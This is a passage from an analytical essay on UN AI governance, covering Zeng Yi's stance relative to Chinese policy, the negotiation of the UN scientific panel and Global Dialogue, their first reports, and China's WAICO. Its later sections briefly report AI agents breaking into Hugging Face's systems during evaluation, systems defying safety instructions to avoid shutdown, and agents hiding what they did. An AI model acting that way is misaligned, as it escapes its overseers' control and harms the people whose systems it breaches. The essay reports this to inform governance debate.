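One reading is that Zeng carried a national position into an international forum. He sat on China's national AI governance committee, and his language about the UN followed the government's. In July 2023 he spoke of its "central role" at the meeting where the ambassador supported its "central coordinating role". In July 2024 the term "main channel" appeared in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), and Jiang and Jiang describe it as the term that China has since used on important occasions. Zeng adopted it two months later in a speech that also praised resolution 78/311 and spoke of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", an official slogan that was also in the seminar's title. The World Internet Conference, which hosted the event, has its headquarters in Beijing, and its founders include China's national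 computer emergency team.

State media strengthen that impression, partly through their choice of what to publish. When the resolution passed, CGTN's *UN adopts China-proposed AI resolution, expert calls it key global attempt* (Zhao, 2024) introduced Zeng as a member of the Advisory Body and reported his view that the resolution was a key attempt to fill a global gap. CGTN's *AI expert Zeng Yi tackles Western-centric AI governance concerns* (2025), a programme notice, used the same UN title for him but contains none of his words. Editors who want an expert to support Chinese policy will tend to pick remarks that do so. The UN's record of his 2023 briefing is better evidence because it contains the whole speech.

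Zeng may instead have spoken as a scientist whose views partly overlap with his government's. His warnings about extinction and his ideas about other species support this reading, since he could not have taken either from the Initiative. In her interview, Zhang Linghan repeatedly explained what China supports and promoted the Initiative by name, whereas Zeng told the Security Council what he thought. The comparison is not entirely fair to Zhang, because a reporter wrote up her answers.

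Zeng went further than the government, but he was not a dissident. The Global Times printed his own version of the briefing the next day, including the warning about extinction, and his centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reposted it as *AI for the good of international peace and security*. He later raised existential risk at the seminar in Beijing. The authorities evidently tolerated the subject, though they did not use his words for it themselves.

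Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter that covered the July 2023 meeting, took the ambassador's remarks as a sign of government concern about extreme risks, and Zeng's as a sign that people in elite Chinese circles worried about long-term catastrophe. Zeng's later statements fit this distinction well. He mostly worked within his government's framework on who should govern AI, and increasingly used its vocabulary, but he had his own views on why AI is dangerous.

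Zeng may also have influenced the government, since advising it was part of his job on the national committee. MIRI lists him among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. No public record shows how much of the government's newer language on catastrophic risk came from him or from the other scientists who advise it.

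## How the scientific panel and the governance dialogue were built

Of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, governments acted first on a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Both were operating by the summer of 2026. The panel closely matches what the Advisory Body's members proposed. The dialogue meets half as often as they wanted and has no provision for reporting AI incidents. Governments barred both bodies from dealing with military AI.

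### The original designs

In the interim report, the members took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review climate research for the world's governments, as their model for assessing AI. They wanted a much faster process for AI, with expert findings about every six months.

By the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body had become more cautious about the comparison and thought that no existing science panel would suit AI without changes. It proposed 30 to 50 experts, working as volunteers and in a personal capacity, for an initial period of three to five years. Governments could nominate candidates and people could nominate themselves, as they had for the Advisory Body. The experts would write:

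- an annual report on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks, showing where scientists agree and where they need more research
- quarterly digests on areas where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks

The panel would have reported to governments more than twice a year, but mostly on the benefits of AI, since the digests did not cover risk. The members hoped it would be a "safe harbour" where researchers from countries and companies that rarely cooperate could compare what they knew. They did not expect it to do its own research. In 2023, Zeng had similarly told the Security Council that experts would find it easier to agree.

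The policy dialogue would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings in New York and Geneva, with one session mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks. Governments would explain their national approaches, then hear from companies and civil society. They would also discuss the panel's reports and could voluntarily share information about AI incidents serious enough to stretch or overwhelm a state agency.

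### Eleven months of negotiation

Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. The text, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reprints in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to a multidisciplinary panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a dialogue that includes governments and other participants. They agreed on the details eleven months later, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica.

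Negotiators argued most about how much influence governments should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Countries of the global North opposed any channel for government influence. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. This gives them a stake in the results, but each cycle takes six or seven years.

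The North largely got what it wanted. Governments can question the AI panel's co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they do not approve its reports. Oweke warns that scientists cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. That risk is real, but a six-year assessment of AI would be out of date by the time it was published, and governments could use an approval stage to weaken findings they disliked.

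The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the terms for the panel and the dialogue.

| | Final report, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's task | Survey AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Review existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy |
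| Panel's reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Annual report, plus thematic briefs when the panel sees fit |
| Size and term | 30–50 members, 3–5 years | 40 members, 3 years |
| Selection | Government nominations and self-nominations | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
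| AI incidents | Voluntary sharing | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | Not excluded | Excluded |

The new selection rules made the panel more of a UN body than the Advisory Body had been. Guterres had chosen the Advisory Body's members himself, but the panel's members needed the Assembly's approval. The resolution also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, excludes UN staff, and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

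Leaving incidents out of the resolution was a bigger loss than halving the number of meetings. The voluntary incident reports were the closest thing to monitoring in the final report, and nothing in the resolution suggests that governments will submit them. A government could still describe an incident when sharing "lessons learned" at the dialogue.

The military exclusion became more explicit during the talks. In the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft, negotiators described the compact as an agreement about the "non-military domain". In the July draft, they expressly applied that limit to the panel and the dialogue, and it stayed in the final text. The Advisory Body had set no such limit and had suggested that the UN's disarmament office might contribute to the dialogue on regulating military systems. Much of what Zeng asked of the Security Council in 2023, on human control of weapons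 and nuclear decisions, therefore falls outside both bodies' work.

During the talks, the campaign group Global Partners Digital questioned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) whether the two bodies would be transparent and respect human rights. The resolution partly meets those concerns by making human rights and human oversight subjects for the dialogue and requiring donors to make their contributions public. But it sets no rules for how the panel reaches its conclusions because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on any.

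### Who objected to the panel

The UN received more than 2,600 applications or nominations for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

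The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

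The timing is odd, because six months earlier the United States had let the resolution that created both bodies pass without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it was willing to force a vote at the same meeting, though on a different subject: it called for one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote no. The American position on the AI panel may have hardened in the following six months. The representative also objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so the United States may have objected partly to the choice of members.

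Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, Uruguay regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in governing AI. Spain's representative replied that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Both statements support international cooperation, but they don't quite answer the charge of overreach. The mandate is a better answer, because it doesn't allow the panel to prescribe policy or the dialogue to make binding rules. Neither could regulate American companies.

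Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour and asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Oweke raises a different concern about independence, that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The members come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States, whose government opposed the panel, have two members each. China's are Wang Jian and Song Haitao. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the e-commerce group's computing business, and now directs a research laboratory. Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

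Neither Zeng nor anyone else from the Advisory Body is on the panel, so his absence is weak evidence about his standing in Beijing or at the UN.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines. The members split into seven working groups, met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They plan to publish the first full annual report in 2027.

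The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was improving faster than people could measure or govern it. Among its main findings:

- More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but use in the global South lags far behind the North.
- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.
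- Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.
- Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late.

These findings are limited to what 40 people could agree on. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that governments should treat them as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She also said national differences had been easier to bridge than expected, which gives some support to Zeng's optimism about experts. However, this was a fairly easy test, since the members were summarising published research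 and did not have to discuss weapons.

The panel's report carries nearly the same disclaimer as the Advisory Body's, including the mistaken use of "unilateral". Wang and Song put their names to a report that warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management keeps falling behind. This wording is closer to Zeng's than to that of the Chinese government's 2023 and 2024 texts, but under the disclaimer neither the two men nor the government is committed to the passage.

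Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. He argued that governments would copy the definition into policy and repeat the omission. His criticism of the definition is fair, and official texts do borrow this kind of wording from one another. But "erases" is too strong, because the panel discusses the power of a few companies at length, and Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that harm comes mainly from design and deployment decisions.

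### Two days in Geneva

Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Estonian co-chair said in his opening speech that nearly 4,000 people were due to take part, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, another automatic transcript. He said the aim was to understand differences between countries, not to eliminate them.

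Guterres was more ambitious, asking for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge for AI companies. He reported some progress on two of the Advisory Body's other recommendations. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a capacity-building network, and he said he would soon send the General Assembly his proposals for a global fund.

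He also acknowledged that the dialogue's mandate was limited to civilian AI, but said that "AI does not respect that line" and called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

The meeting had no power to adopt any of this. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the dialogue's outputs are summaries by the co-chairs and contributions to other UN processes. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the dialogue had "called for" such a system, but this referred to what people argued in Geneva, not a decision by governments.

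The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should come closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

### The panel's first briefs

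In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief on the case on 21 September, ahead of its annual report. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system.

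The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

This is the kind of ad hoc warning that the Advisory Body had in mind. The panel produced it within weeks, but that speed meant less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version. The panel also has no right to demand information, since the resolution does not oblige companies or governments to report incidents to it.

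The brief is directly relevant to one of the Advisory Body's thresholds for reconsidering an international agency, the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Its mandate does not let it recommend an agency, so governments would have to conclude for themselves that one is needed.

Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, which Gill heads. Gill and his office still coordinate it, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The United Nations says that they do not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN approves the findings.

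A brief on capacity-building followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. The language finding supports Zeng's 2024 argument that capacity-building should include safety, because if a country only gains access to a model, its people may have weaker protections than English speakers do.

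### China's support for the UN

China has backed both bodies from the start. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered at the launch of the dialogue on 25 September 2025, Ma (2025) called the resolution "a significant step forward". He supported the UN as the "main channel" and said AI governance could not belong only to wealthy nations. He also warned against "overstretching" national security, a common complaint about US technology controls.

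Chinese officials repeated most of this in 2026. In February, China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The panel's November brief fits that request, though many other developing countries wanted the same. In May, Ambassador Fu Cong urged countries to use the panel and the dialogue to deliver "practical outcomes" (*Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

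Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Ambassador Jia Guide spoke of "digital sovereignty" at the Geneva dialogue. He meant that countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. Zeng's "data sovereignty" was about where countries store their data. Jia's version is more obviously about competition with the United States, since it would protect a government's right to buy Chinese AI.

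In his August speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's AI coordinator, called the UN-centred system "irreplaceable" and praised both new bodies. He also listed a new Chinese-led organization among China's contributions to the world.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

That organization, WAICO, is separate from the UN. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia.

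WAICO may complement the UN. Its founding agreement requires it to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Ma had said that WAICO and the dialogue would reinforce each other, and Guterres attended the signing. The next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If WAICO trains officials and shares technology, it would also do work that the UN has little money for. At the same conference, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years.

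Others see WAICO as a rival to the UN dialogue. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as a push to shape global governance "outside the United Nations system". The president of Kazakhstan, a founding member, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. That role would go beyond running training courses and overlap with the UN dialogue's purpose.

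Guterres seems to have been aware of the problem. In *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table is now being built" through the UN dialogue. As a guest in Shanghai, he praised his hosts warmly, but he did not give that role to WAICO.

WAICO is too new to judge by its work, and the reports of its launch mention no power to make binding rules. Chinese officials have consistently presented it as support for the UN, and Zeng's idea of the UN as a coordinator of other platforms would allow for it. But WAICO has its own founding agreement, members and headquarters, while the UN dialogue meets for two days a year and may not survive the 2027 review. If governments let the dialogue lapse, or it produces only summaries, WAICO's members could start agreeing on AI rules in Shanghai, even if China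 never meant WAICO to compete with the UN.
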